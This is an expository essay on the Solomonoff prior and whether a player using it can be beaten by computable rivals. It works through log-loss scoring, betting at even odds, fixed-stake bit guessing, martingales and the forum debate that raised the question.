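# Whether the Solomonoff prior can win every game, and how a lucky player can beat any prior

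## The Solomonoff prior and what it means to win a game

The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to sequences of data before any data arrive. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published the idea in 1964. The prior gives some probability to every pattern that a computer program can describe, and more to patterns with short programs. As data arrive, probability shifts toward the patterns that fit them.

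Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the Solomonoff prior essentially solves the problem of induction, the old puzzle of what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past. That would be surprising if true. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that most Bayesians think every prior builds in assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and that machine learning has a similar lesson, known as "no free lunch".

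One way to test the claim is to have a reasoner who uses this prior play many rounds of a game against an ordinary computer program, and see whether the program can ever get far ahead. The answer depends on the game and on what "far ahead" means, so both need to be defined first.

### Sequences, predictors and updating

Most of the games use a binary sequence, a string of 0s and 1s that arrives one bit at a time. The environment is whatever produces the bits and the payoffs. A predictor is a rule that takes the bits so far and returns a probability for the next one. The fair-coin predictor always returns 1/2. A "sticky" predictor might return 1/2 for the first bit and then assign probability 0.9 to a repeat of the previous bit.

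Multiplying these probabilities gives a probability for a whole string. The sticky predictor gives 000 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, while the fair coin gives it 0.125. So one can also write a predictor as a function ν(x), the probability that the sequence starts with the string x. The probability of a 1 after x is then ν(x1)/ν(x).

A player's prior is the probabilities she assigns to possible sequences or environments before seeing any data. Bayesian updating multiplies the weight on each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose a player puts half her belief on a fair coin and half on "every bit is 1", and then sees 111. The fair coin gave this a probability of 1/8 and the other hypothesis gave it 1, so her belief in "every bit is 1" rises to 8/9. Her probability that the next bit is 1 becomes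 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2, or 17/18. If the next bit is 0 instead, her belief in "every bit is 1" drops to zero and stays there.

### Computable and lower semicomputable

A sequence is computable if some program outputs it, with no limit on time or memory. The alternating sequence 010101… and the binary digits of π are both computable. A sequence that is not computable is the one whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program in a numbered list of all programs eventually halts, and 0 otherwise. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every n. A predictor is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy.

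A quantity has the weaker property of lower semicomputability if a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that never decrease and that converge to it. One example is the probability that a program chosen by coin flips eventually halts. To approximate it, one can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^−n to a running total whenever a program of n bits halts. Nobody can tell at any stage how much is still to be added, since a program that has run for a billion steps may halt on the next one. A predictor is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate all its string probabilities ν(x) from below in this way.

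The mixture uses the lower semicomputable predictors because a program can list them all. Mixing only the computable predictors would be more natural, but no program can list exactly those, because it would have to know which candidate programs get stuck. Sterkenburg presents the wider class, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made precise around 1970, as an attempt to get round this obstacle. Conveniently, a mixture of everything in the class can itself belong to the class.

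### The mixture

The Solomonoff prior, written M, is that mixture:

M(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x)

The sum runs over every lower semicomputable predictor ν. The weight w_ν is about 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. If the shortest program is 10 bits long, the weight is about 1/1,024, and if it is 20 bits long, the weight is about a millionth.

The same prior can also be described using a universal machine, a computer that can run any program written for any other computer. If the machine's program is a sequence of coin flips, M(x) is the chance that its output starts with x. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two constructions give the same family of priors. The main step of the proof splits each working input to a universal machine into a code word, which names some machine, and the input for that machine.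 The chance of flipping the code word is that machine's weight, and the random input that follows turns the machine into a predictor.

The property of M that matters most for the games is dominance. For every predictor ν in the mixture and every string x,

M(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x)

This holds because M(x) is a sum that includes the term w_ν ν(x), and none of the other terms is negative. If a predictor with weight 1/1,024 gives some string a probability of 0.4, M gives that string at least 0.4/1,024. The factor of 1/1,024 stays the same however long the string gets. Sterkenburg argues that M is provably a good predictor because of dominance, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. That seems right about the proofs, although program lengths do determine the weights.

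### Some awkward facts about M

M is not computable. If a program could compute its forecasts, a slightly longer program could print, at every step, a bit to which M gave a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence would be computable. M's forecasts converge to the truth on every computable sequence, but they could not converge on this one, because M would never give the next bit a probability above 1/2. So no program can compute M's forecasts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out how far from computable M is. The string probabilities M(x) are lower semicomputable, but the next-bit forecasts are only limit computable, which means a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, though they may move up and down first.

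So the player in these games is an ideal that nobody can build, and an approximation does not keep all of its guarantees. A real forecaster has to stop refining the estimate and announce a number. Sterkenburg notes that if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which lacks the universality that made M attractive.

M also depends on the choice of universal machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Any two universal machines can simulate each other with a translator of fixed length, so Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, speak of a set of Solomonoff priors that differ only by a multiplicative constant. The constant can be enormous, because for any string, however complicated, some universal machine has a one-bit program that prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter set such machines aside as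 unnatural, but concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition. Changing the machine can therefore make a fixed guaranteed margin in the games tiny or astronomical, but not unlimited.

Finally, M's probabilities can sum to less than one. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so they count toward M(x) but not toward M(x0) or M(x1). Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss whether the missing probability could be a real chance that the sequence ends or a defect of the predictor. In a game that always has a next round, the second reading makes more sense, and the remedy is to rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. If M gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 0, the normalised version gives 2/3 and 1/3. Normalising never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance survives. However, no program can approximate the normalised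 prior from below any more, as Hutter (2005) explains in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. From here on, M means the normalised version whenever it is used to play a game.

### From a prior to a player

A prior only assigns probabilities, so playing a game also requires a rule that turns those probabilities into choices. The usual rule is to pick the move with the highest expected payoff (or the lowest expected loss).

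Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the rule with a patient who has a 10% chance of cancer after a medical test. Missing a cancer carries a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for predicting cancer and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for predicting no cancer (printed as 0.01 in the treatise, evidently a slip). Under the rule, the right prediction is therefore cancer, even though the patient is probably healthy.

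The Solomonoff player updates M on everything seen so far and follows this rule. Its moves therefore depend on the payoffs as well as on M. For example, a player who thinks a 1 is 51% likely and one who thinks it is 99% likely make the same move if they can only call 0 or 1 for a fixed stake, but very different moves if they must give a probability. Once the rule includes a fixed way of breaking ties, it is also deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same move. The Solomonoff player is therefore distinct from a player who holds the same prior but sometimes flips a coin.

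When moves can affect what happens next, the player needs a prior over environments that respond to actions, not just over bit sequences. Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI uses a universal prior of this kind.

### What counts as winning

The player's regret is how much less it has earned than a named rival by a given round. The rivals of interest are computable strategies, and we can't expect regret against them never to rise above zero. A program that predicts only 0s is perfect on the sequence 000…, while M starts out unsure and earns less at first. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses this case to show that a single machine can beat Solomonoff prediction on a single sequence. A reasonable goal is to limit regret, and the later games use three different limits.

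Under the strictest definition of winning, the player is never behind a rival by more than an additive constant. The constant may depend on the rival, but not on the sequence or the number of rounds. If it is 10 points, the player is at most 10 points behind, whether after a hundred rounds or a billion.

In games where money compounds, the natural standard is a multiplicative constant, meaning that the player always has at least a fixed fraction of the rival's fortune. The gap in cash can still be large. If the fraction is 1/1,024, the player may have only $1,024 when the rival has $1,048,576, and the gap can keep growing as the rival gets richer. Taking logarithms turns a fixed ratio between two fortunes into a fixed difference, so the multiplicative and additive standards are often the same result in different units.

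A weaker standard requires only that the player's regret per round shrink toward zero. Total regret can grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret is the square root of the number of rounds, the player is 100 points behind after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 points behind after a million, or 0.001 per round. A player who meets the additive standard also meets this one, because a fixed amount is spread over more and more rounds, while a player who falls behind by a point every round meets neither. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes Solomonoff prediction in per-round terms, with an average extra loss per symbol that shrinks as observations accumulate.

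Guarantees also differ in which sequences they cover. Sterkenburg distinguishes universal reliability from universal optimality. A predictor is universally reliable if its forecasts converge to the truth whenever a computable process generates the data. It is universally optimal if it does about as well as any computable predictor on every sequence, including sequences that no program could produce. Optimality assumes nothing about the data, only that the competing predictors are computable, and it is the claim that the games challenge.

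A lucky player is one whose starting assumption fits the actual environment, even though no observation supported it at the start. For example, a player is lucky if they assume before seeing the first bit that every bit will be 0, and are right.

### How the question arose

The dispute behind these games began on a small mailing list about logic. In May 2009 Wei Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, agreed with an objection by Abram Demski, another member, that Solomonoff's distribution assumes a computable universe, and added an argument that no prior could be truly universal. For any prior P, there is a smallest integer to which P gives a probability below one over some gigantic but easily named number. That description of the integer is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give it a higher probability than P does.

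Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, replied the same day that this misread the purpose of the distribution. He wrote that it was "trying to beat any computable probability distribution" that someone could put over the universe, and that it did not assume the universe is computable. A human whose reasoning is computable would already be in the mixture, even when thinking about uncomputable things. In the terms above, he was defending optimality and dropping the requirement of reliability.

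At first Dai accepted that a computable human could not beat the Solomonoff distribution in a prediction game. Demski objected that other uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's, so the argument did not single it out. On 10 June Dai gave a counterexample, a bit-guessing game in which a being with more than computable powers picks the sequence and a trivial program outscores the Solomonoff player without limit. Yudkowsky objected to the scoring because the proofs he had in mind concerned accumulated log probabilities, but he agreed that an environment could be set up to make a decision process wrong every time. Dai considered that reason enough to keep looking for something better. His *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) still lists as unsettled whether the method is "good enough" for practical purposes.

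In between, the argument had moved to the web forum LessWrong. On 21 February 2011, in *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, the user cousin_it (2011) restated Yudkowsky's claim in a form that can be checked. If both sides add up the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what happened, no human whose reasoning is computable can finish more than a constant ahead of Solomonoff's distribution, even in an uncomputable universe. Two days later cousin_it compared three games. In the first, both players state a probability for the next bit and score the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. In the second, each player starts with a sum of money and bets any part of what they have on the next bit at even odds. In the third, which is Dai's, each player calls 0 or 1, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. cousin_it concluded that the Solomonoff player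 is safe in the first two games but can lose badly in the third.

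## Scoring forecasts and betting money: two games the Solomonoff player cannot lose by much

In the first of cousin_it's three games, a player's score each round is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual bit. Using base 2 gives the score in bits. A probability of 1/2 scores −1, 1/4 scores −2, and 1 scores 0. Scores are never positive, so it is easier to count losses. A player's loss in a round is −log₂ of the probability they gave to the actual bit, and the player with the lower total loss wins.

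This scoring rule rewards honesty. Suppose a player thinks a 1 has a probability of 0.7. If she says 0.7, she expects to lose about 0.88 bits. If she says 0.5, she loses exactly 1 bit, and if she exaggerates to 0.9, she expects to lose about 1.10 bits. The Solomonoff player, who makes the move with the best expected payoff, therefore announces M's own forecast.

### The bound and its proof

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, and the product of a predictor's forecasts is the probability it gives to the whole string. So after the string x, the Solomonoff player's total loss is −log₂ M(x), and the total loss of a rival who uses the predictor ν is −log₂ ν(x). Dominance guarantees that M(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x). Taking logarithms of both sides and reversing the signs gives

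−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w_ν)

The last term depends on the rival but not on x or the number of rounds, so the Solomonoff player meets the additive standard. The derivation assumes nothing about what produced x, so the inequality holds whether a program printed the sequence, someone flipped coins, or an opponent chose every bit to make the player do badly.

If the rival's weight is 2^−20, the constant is 20 bits. The Solomonoff player has lost at most 320 bits when the rival has lost 300, and at most 300,020 when the rival has lost 300,000.

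The player from the previous section puts half her belief on a fair coin and half on "every bit is 1". If the sequence is 1111, her forecasts for a 1 are 3/4, 5/6, 9/10 and 17/18, and her losses are about 0.42, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.08 bits. The total is 0.91, and it stays below 1 bit however many more 1s arrive. If the fourth bit is a 0 instead, she loses 4.17 bits in that round because she gave it a probability of 1/18. Her total is then exactly 5 bits, against 4 for the fair coin. Each rival started with a weight of 1/2, so her total loss can never exceed either rival's by more than log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

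Bayesian updating limits the rival's lead. After the string x, the rival's weight in the mixture changes from w_ν to w_ν ν(x)/M(x), and the ratio ν(x)/M(x) is 2 raised to the power of the rival's lead, so each bit of lead doubles the rival's weight. A rival that starts with weight 2^−20 has weight 1/2 when it is 19 bits ahead. It can never get more than 20 bits ahead, because no weight can exceed 1. As its lead approaches that limit, the Solomonoff player makes almost the same forecasts as the rival.

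### How large is the constant?

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* gives the constant as the length of the program that makes the universal machine imitate the rival. For a short rule this may be a few dozen bits, but a 10-kilobyte forecasting program is 80,000 bits long. If that program predicts every bit perfectly, the Solomonoff player could do no better than coin-flipping for the first 80,000 rounds without violating the bound. The guarantee is therefore weak in short games against complicated rivals.

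Different weights would not help much. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that if a short program can approximate another set of weights from below, those weights improve on 2^−K(ν) by at most a constant factor, which depends on the program's length. A player could give a favourite rival a weight of 1/2, but a program that computes such weights has to specify the rival, so it is about as long as the rival's own program. This partly answers Sterkenburg's doubt about what the preference for simplicity adds. The theorem holds with any positive weights, but the simplicity weights keep the constants about as small as they can be for all rivals at once.

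No single constant limits how much more the Solomonoff player can lose than every rival. For any string of 1,000 bits, some predictor has that string built in and loses nothing on it. If the bits came from a fair coin, the Solomonoff player will have lost roughly 1,000 bits. But the predictor needs a program of about 1,000 bits, so its lead is within the limit set by its program's length. To use that predictor, a player would have had to pick it before the game from 2^1000 equally good candidates.

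### Betting at even odds

In the second game, the players start with equal sums, say $1 each, and bet any part of their money on the next bit at even odds, so nobody can go below zero. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) traces this game to the French mathematician Jean Ville. Ville wanted a test of whether a sequence looks random, and thought it more natural for a player to bet from a limited fund than to run up unlimited debts.

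A bet is a forecast in another form. A player with $100 who stakes $40 on 1 ends the round with $140 or $60. She would get the same result by dividing the whole $100, with $70 on 1 and $30 on 0, if the casino doubles the money on the winning side and keeps the rest. The fractions 0.7 and 0.3 work like probabilities. If the fraction on the actual bit is q, her money grows by a factor of 2q. After n rounds, a player who started with $1 therefore has

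capital = 2^n × ν(x)

where ν(x) is the product of the fractions she placed on the bits that came up. A player who uses the fair-coin predictor splits her money equally every time and always has $1.

The dominance inequality now carries over at once:

2^n M(x) ≥ w_ν × 2^n ν(x)

The left side is the Solomonoff player's capital, and the right side is the rival's capital times a fixed fraction. Against a rival with weight 2^−20, the Solomonoff player always has at least 1/1,048,576 of the rival's money. This bound is multiplicative, whereas the bound in the first game was additive. It holds because the Solomonoff player in effect divides the starting dollar among funds, one for each predictor, and never moves money between them. The fund that follows the rival always holds w_ν times the rival's capital, and the other funds' balances cannot be negative.

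This only works if the player bets in the right way. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) points out that a gambler who maximises expected gain in a single round puts everything on the likeliest outcome. If the game repeats and she reinvests her money, she does better to divide it among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, which is called Kelly gambling. Suppose a player gives each bit a 51% chance of being 1, independently of the others. Staking everything on 1 each time maximises her expected money, but leaves only about a 0.12% chance that she has any after ten rounds. After one wrong guess she has nothing, which is less than any fixed fraction of a rival's money, even if the rival never bets.

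So the Solomonoff player is safe in the money game only if the payoff is the logarithm of the money, not the money itself. With a logarithmic payoff, it is best to bet in proportion to one's probabilities, for the same reason that honesty is best in the first game. Since M gives every finite string a nonzero probability, a Solomonoff player who bets this way never goes broke.

The idea of betting by algorithmic complexity is older than the forum debate. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) describes a scheme that Thomas Cover, an American information theorist, introduced in 1974. The gambler sets each bet by comparing the shortest encoding of the sequence so far with a 0 added to the shortest encoding with a 1 added. According to *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, a gambler who can compress n bits to C bits can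 double her money at least n − C times. If a sequence of 1,000 bits compresses to 300, she can double it at least 700 times. No program can carry out the scheme, because it requires the length of the shortest description, which is not computable.

*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* also warns that the scheme may do less well on real financial data. The processes behind such data can make some very simple patterns improbable, and then it is a mistake to bet on the bit that keeps the sequence simple. However, dominance limits the loss for a player who bets by M. If a program can model the process that avoids those patterns, the mixture includes that program, and the Solomonoff player keeps at least a fixed fraction of what betting by it would earn.

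### The maximal supermartingale

Mathematicians usually state the money result in terms of martingales. A martingale is a function m(x) that gives a player's capital after each string x. At even odds, the capital before a round is the average of the two amounts the player could have after it:

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1))/2

A supermartingale describes a player who may also throw money away, so m(x) can be larger than this average. Muchnik (2008), in *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales*, states the standard theorem that one of the supermartingales a program can approximate from below is maximal, up to a constant factor. Its capital is always at least a fixed fraction of any other's.

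Bienvenu and Shen identify this maximal supermartingale as the universal prior M(x) divided by the fair-coin probability 2^−n, which is 2^n M(x), the Solomonoff player's capital. In each round, the player throws away a share of her money equal to M's missing probability. If M gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 0, she discards a tenth. Normalising M amounts to betting that tenth as well.

A strategy wins on a sequence if its capital grows without limit. The maximal supermartingale wins on every sequence where any other strategy in the mixture wins, so the Solomonoff player fails to win only where all the others fail too. The sequences on which they all fail are exactly those that Per Martin-Löf defined as random in 1966.

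The condition about approximation from below matters here too. As Muchnik notes, there is no maximal martingale among the computable ones. The argument that M is not computable also applies here. A program can print a sequence on which a given computable strategy never makes money, while a rival who knows the program doubles her money every round. The wider class, which allows approximation from below, does have a maximal member, but the German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr, who brought these strategies into the theory of randomness, disliked that class. Bienvenu and Shen report that he saw no evident reason to approximate a player's capital from below and not from above. Sterkenburg makes much the same complaint about the predictors in M.

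### Why a hostile sequence does little damage

Suppose the environment computes M's forecast in each round and then outputs the bit to which M gave the lower probability. No program could generate this sequence, so M's forecasts need not converge to the truth on it. The fair-coin predictor loses exactly 1 bit per round. M loses at least that much, and more whenever its forecast differs from 50:50. Even on this hostile sequence, the guarantee limits M's total extra loss to a constant.

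They cannot, because the fair coin is itself a rival in the mixture. Let its weight be 2^−c, and let M give the wrong bit a probability of 1/2 + ε_t in round t, which leaves 1/2 − ε_t for the actual bit. M's loss beyond the fair coin's 1 bit is then

−log₂(1/2 − ε_t) − 1 = −log₂(1 − 2ε_t) ≥ 2ε_t/ln 2

The last step uses the fact that −ln(1 − u) is never less than u. By the bound, these extra losses add up to at most c bits over the whole game, however long it lasts. Therefore

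Σ ε_t ≤ c ln 2/2

For c = 10, the errors add up to less than 3.5 over infinitely many rounds. The exact formula for the extra loss also limits how often M can be badly wrong:

| Probability M gives to the wrong bit | Extra loss in that round (bits) | Most rounds in which this can happen, if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% or more | at least 0.029 | 343 |
| 60% or more | at least 0.32 | 31 |
| 75% or more | at least 1 | 10 |
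| 90% or more | at least 2.3 | 4 |
| 99% or more | at least 5.6 | 1 |

So M's forecasts approach 50:50 fairly fast. The errors cannot shrink as slowly as 1/t, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the bound doesn't fix when the errors occur, so it would allow a million forecasts very close to 50:50 followed by one bad one.

In the money game, the same sequence multiplies the Solomonoff player's capital by 1 − 2ε_t each round. If c = 10 and she starts with $1, her capital never drops below 1/1,024 of a dollar, or about a tenth of a cent. This counts as safe under the multiplicative standard, even though she can lose about 99.9% of her money. She keeps the rest because her stakes shrink as the forecasts approach 50:50, which cannot happen in a game with a fixed stake.

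### Two definitions of M

The proof of the bound takes one line because it defines M as a mixture of predictors. It would take more work if it defined M as the output of a universal machine running on coin flips. In the comments on *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, cousin_it wrote that showing that the two definitions agree was the tricky part, and that the conclusion was trivial after that.

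This might cause trouble because a program with a fixed input prints one definite sequence, and a single wrong bit eliminates it. A forecaster who says "70% chance of a 1" isn't eliminated by a 0, so it isn't obvious how these programs can represent the forecaster.

She corresponds to a family of programs. Each consists of her forecasting rule followed by a string of random bits, which the machine uses to draw a sequence from her probabilities. If she always gives a 1 a probability of 0.7, then 70% of the random strings produce a sequence that starts with 1, and 49% produce one that starts with 11. As data arrive, most of the programs print something that doesn't match and are eliminated. The fraction that remains after the string x is ν(x), the probability she gave x.

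Drawing an outcome takes more care when a program can only approximate the predictor from below. Another commenter on *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* sketched a method for a single outcome. The program reads its random input as a number y between 0 and 1, keeps a running total of the probability the approximation has assigned so far, and prints the outcome whose added probability takes the total past y. If the approximation assigns 0.2 to A, then 0.5 to B, then another 0.1 to A, and then nothing more, the program prints B for an input of 0.6 and never prints anything for inputs above 0.8.

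The commenter thought the version for endless sequences looked harder. For these, the portions for x0 and x1 must lie inside the portion already given to x. Wood and colleagues rely here on the textbook lemma that, apart from a technicality about the empty string, every lower semicomputable predictor describes the output of some machine fed with coin flips. The code-word argument in the previous section then gives dominance.

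If the rival is computable, data compression gives a more direct argument. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses a predictor's forecasts to encode a string. If the rival gives a string x a probability of 2^−300, the code for x is about 300 bits long. Putting a d-bit decoder that contains the rival's forecasting rule in front of this code gives a program of about 300 + d bits that prints x. Coin flips produce that program with probability about 2^−(300+d), so M(x) is at least about 2^−d times the rival's probability.

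### When the universe is not computable

The bound makes Yudkowsky's reply to Dai precise. Call a forecaster computable if a program can calculate the next probability it assigns in a bit sequence. For each computable forecaster, the probability it gives the data is at most a constant times the probability M gives, and the constant is the same for every sequence and every length. The bound requires only the forecaster to be computable, not the universe, so it makes sense to think of the items in the mixture as methods of reasoning rather than possible worlds.

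Suppose a device prints, digit by digit, the probability that a program chosen by coin flips eventually halts. No program can produce these digits, and they are Martin-Löf random. A person who correctly guesses what the device is cannot calculate the next digit, so her guess gives her no lasting advantage in forecasting the device itself.

She might still use the digits to forecast other things, such as which theorems mathematicians will prove, because the first n digits contain enough information to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. But if the digits are part of the sequence that both players see, her method is an ordinary computation on past data. The mixture contains that method, so the Solomonoff player will learn to use the digits about as well as she does. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* similarly claims that the universal mixture predicts better than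 classical mixtures over a continuous range of hypotheses, even in uncomputable environments.

The strength of this argument depends on whether human reasoning is computable. Sterkenburg finds it more plausible that human reasoning is computable than that the world is, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". He also compares the argument with one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that induction might fail but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. Such a guarantee is relative, so if every computable method does badly on a sequence, the Solomonoff player may do just as badly.

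The bound also covers total loss, not individual forecasts. Sterkenburg notes that M's forecasts need not converge to the correct bits whenever a rival's do. If the rival's total loss is finite, so is M's, and M's forecasts must converge. But a rival can converge so slowly that its total loss grows without limit. M can then build up a lead in some rounds and lose it in an occasional terrible one, without ever exceeding the bound.

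Finally, the guarantee covers only rivals in the mixture. Sterkenburg's version of the theorem shows that any Bayesian mixture has the same guarantee against its own members. Even a mixture of just a fair coin and "every bit is 1" has it, and M is special only because it has so many members. No constant limits how far M can fall behind a rival outside the mixture. For example, a rival who knows the hostile sequence in advance loses nothing, while M loses at least 1 bit in every round.

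## Guessing the next bit for a fixed stake

In the third game, players no longer choose how much to risk. In each round, every player must call 0 or 1, winning a dollar if the call is right and losing a dollar if it is wrong. Debts can grow without limit. If M gives a 1 the probability p, the expected payoff is 2p − 1 dollars for calling 1 and 1 − 2p dollars for calling 0. The Solomonoff player therefore calls whichever bit is more probable under M, and calls 0, say, if the two are equally probable.

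The Solomonoff player is a function F that takes the bits so far and returns a guess for the next bit. Any player who never randomises is also such a function, even if no program can compute the guesses.

### A sequence that makes every call wrong

For any such F, the hostile sequence is

b_{n+1} = 1 − F(b_1…b_n)

Each bit is the opposite of F's guess after seeing the earlier bits, so F is wrong in every round and has lost n dollars after n rounds. In a follow-up post, *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now*, cousin_it treats it as obvious that such a sequence can make any deterministic strategy lose badly.

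Suppose F predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the first bit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are now tied, so it predicts 0 and the third bit is 1. The hostile sequence is 101010…, which almost any other method would learn quickly.

F gives exactly one guess for every finite string, so the formula fixes, bit by bit, a sequence that fools the Solomonoff player every time. The sequence only has to exist, and no program has to be able to print it. One reader of cousin_it's comparison of the three games doubted that a sequence could do this, and also asked whether the player could at least tie with a human rival by working out the human's guess and copying it. If the human's guesses follow a fixed rule, a player who copies them is also a function of the past bits, so some sequence fools that player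 every time too.

### Two players who never change their call

Two rivals join the game, one who always calls 0 and one who always calls 1. If z of the first n bits are 0s, "always 0" has won z dollars and lost n − z, for a total of 2z − n. "Always 1" has n − 2z. The two totals sum to zero, so after every round at least one of them is zero or above. F has −n, so "always 0" leads F by 2z dollars, which is twice the number of 0s, and "always 1" leads F by twice the number of 1s.

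Here is how a game of 1,000 rounds might go:

| Rounds played | 0s so far | F | Always 0 | Always 1 | Lead of "always 0" over F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | −$100 | +$8 | −$8 | $108 |
| 400 | 190 | −$400 | −$20 | +$20 | $380 |
| 1,000 | 530 | −$1,000 | +$60 | −$60 | $1,060 |

For some players, one of these leads is zero. If F always calls 0, the hostile sequence is 111…, and "always 0" does exactly as badly as F. This can't happen to the Solomonoff player. Dai, who used "always 0" as the rival in 2009, argued from intuition that the player would call 1 infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction. If the player called only 0 from some round on, every later bit would be a 1. A program could print that sequence, so M's forecasts would converge on it and the player would start calling 1. The lead of "always 0" therefore grows without limit.

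cousin_it also suggested that one of the two constant players would stay afloat, because whenever one sinks the other rises, but wrote only that this "seems likely". The zero-sum argument doesn't prove it, since the two players could take turns being in debt, as they do in the table. In fact, against the Solomonoff player they have to take turns.

To see why, go back to the money game. M never gives the actual bit of the hostile sequence more than 1/2, so a player who bets by M never has more than the $1 she started with. By dominance, no program can then win an unlimited amount by betting on this sequence. Now suppose that "always 0" never went into debt. There would be two possibilities:

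- Its total might rise without limit. Then a program that staked a dollar on 0 in every round would also win without limit.
- Otherwise, there would be a lowest level to which its total returned infinitely often. From some point on, the total would never drop below that level, so every bit that came up while it stood there would be a 0. A program that staked a dollar on 0 only at that level would lose finitely many bets and win infinitely many.

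Dominance rules out both. The same argument works for the player who always guesses 1, so each constant player is in debt at some point, though the two are never in debt in the same round.

Dominance also keeps the 0s and 1s close to balanced. If 600 of the first 1,000 bits were 0s, a rival in the money game could have multiplied her money by about 2^29 by always putting 60% of it on 0. She can't have done that if her predictor has a weight of, say, 2^−20. So the share of 0s approaches one half, and over a long game each constant player gets ahead of the Solomonoff player by about a dollar per round.

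### Why good forecasts don't help

Meanwhile, M's forecasts on the same sequence approach 50:50 so fast that their total error is finite, as the previous section showed. In the 2009 thread that Dai started, Yudkowsky imagined an environment that always puts a tiger behind whichever door a decision process chooses and a lady behind the other. He expected the forecaster's probabilities to get so close to 50% that it would lose only a finite amount to someone who treated the doors as a fair coin.

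The two results are compatible because a wrong call loses a whole dollar even if M only slightly favors the bit called. If M gives the wrong bit a probability of 1/2 + ε, the Solomonoff player calls it expecting to win 2ε dollars. If the fair coin has a weight of 2^−10, the earlier bound on the errors limits the total of these expected winnings to less than $7, however long the game lasts. After 1,000 rounds, the player has lost $1,000.

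In the money game, a player with the same forecast would have risked only a fraction 2ε of her capital. In the fixed-stake game, forecasts of 50.0001% and 49.9999% for a 1 lead to opposite guesses, so even a vanishingly small forecast error can turn a one-dollar win into a one-dollar loss.

### What a minimum stake does to a gambler

A fixed stake is an extreme case of a common restriction on bet sizes. Casinos don't accept arbitrarily small bets, so *How powerful are integer-valued martingales?* by Bienvenu, Stephan and Teutsch studies gamblers who must stake whole numbers of dollars. Unlike players in the third game, these gamblers can sit out a round and can't go into debt.

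Suppose a gambler starts with $1, can bet fractions, and stakes half her money on 1 in every round. She can still recover however many rounds she has lost. After ten losses, for example, she has about a tenth of a cent, but 18 wins in a row would then take her back above $1.

A whole-dollar gambler has no such protection. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that every history has a continuation that makes him stop betting forever. If some continuation would leave him with less money than he has now, we follow it, then repeat the search from there. He loses at least a dollar each time, so a gambler who starts with $50 can lose this way at most 50 times. After that, no continuation can reduce his money, so he must have stopped betting, because any bet at even odds could lose.

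*Effective Martingales with Restricted Wagers* (Peretz, 2013) illustrates this with a casino. The first gambler enters with two cents. In each round, she bets on heads, staking half of whatever she has beyond a whole number of dollars. An endless line of other gamblers then announce their strategies, which can bet only whole dollars. The casino chooses tosses that make the second gambler stop betting for good, then adds heads until the first gambler has gained a dollar. It repeats this for each of the remaining gamblers. The first gambler's winnings grow without limit because she never risks a whole dollar she has already won, while every other gambler eventually stops betting.

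A gambler restricted to whole-dollar bets can fail to profit from even a crude pattern. Bienvenu and colleagues show that on some sequences no computable whole-dollar strategy wins without limit, even though the proportions of 0s and 1s don't settle at one half. A gambler who can make small enough bets could profit from the imbalance.

They left open whether the whole-dollar gambler's disadvantage comes from the minimum bet alone or also from having to bet exact multiples of it. Peretz proved that both matter. On some sequences, a gambler who can stake any amount, however small, wins without limit, but no gambler who must stake at least $1 does. On others, a gambler who can stake any amount from $1 up wins without limit, but no whole-dollar gambler does.

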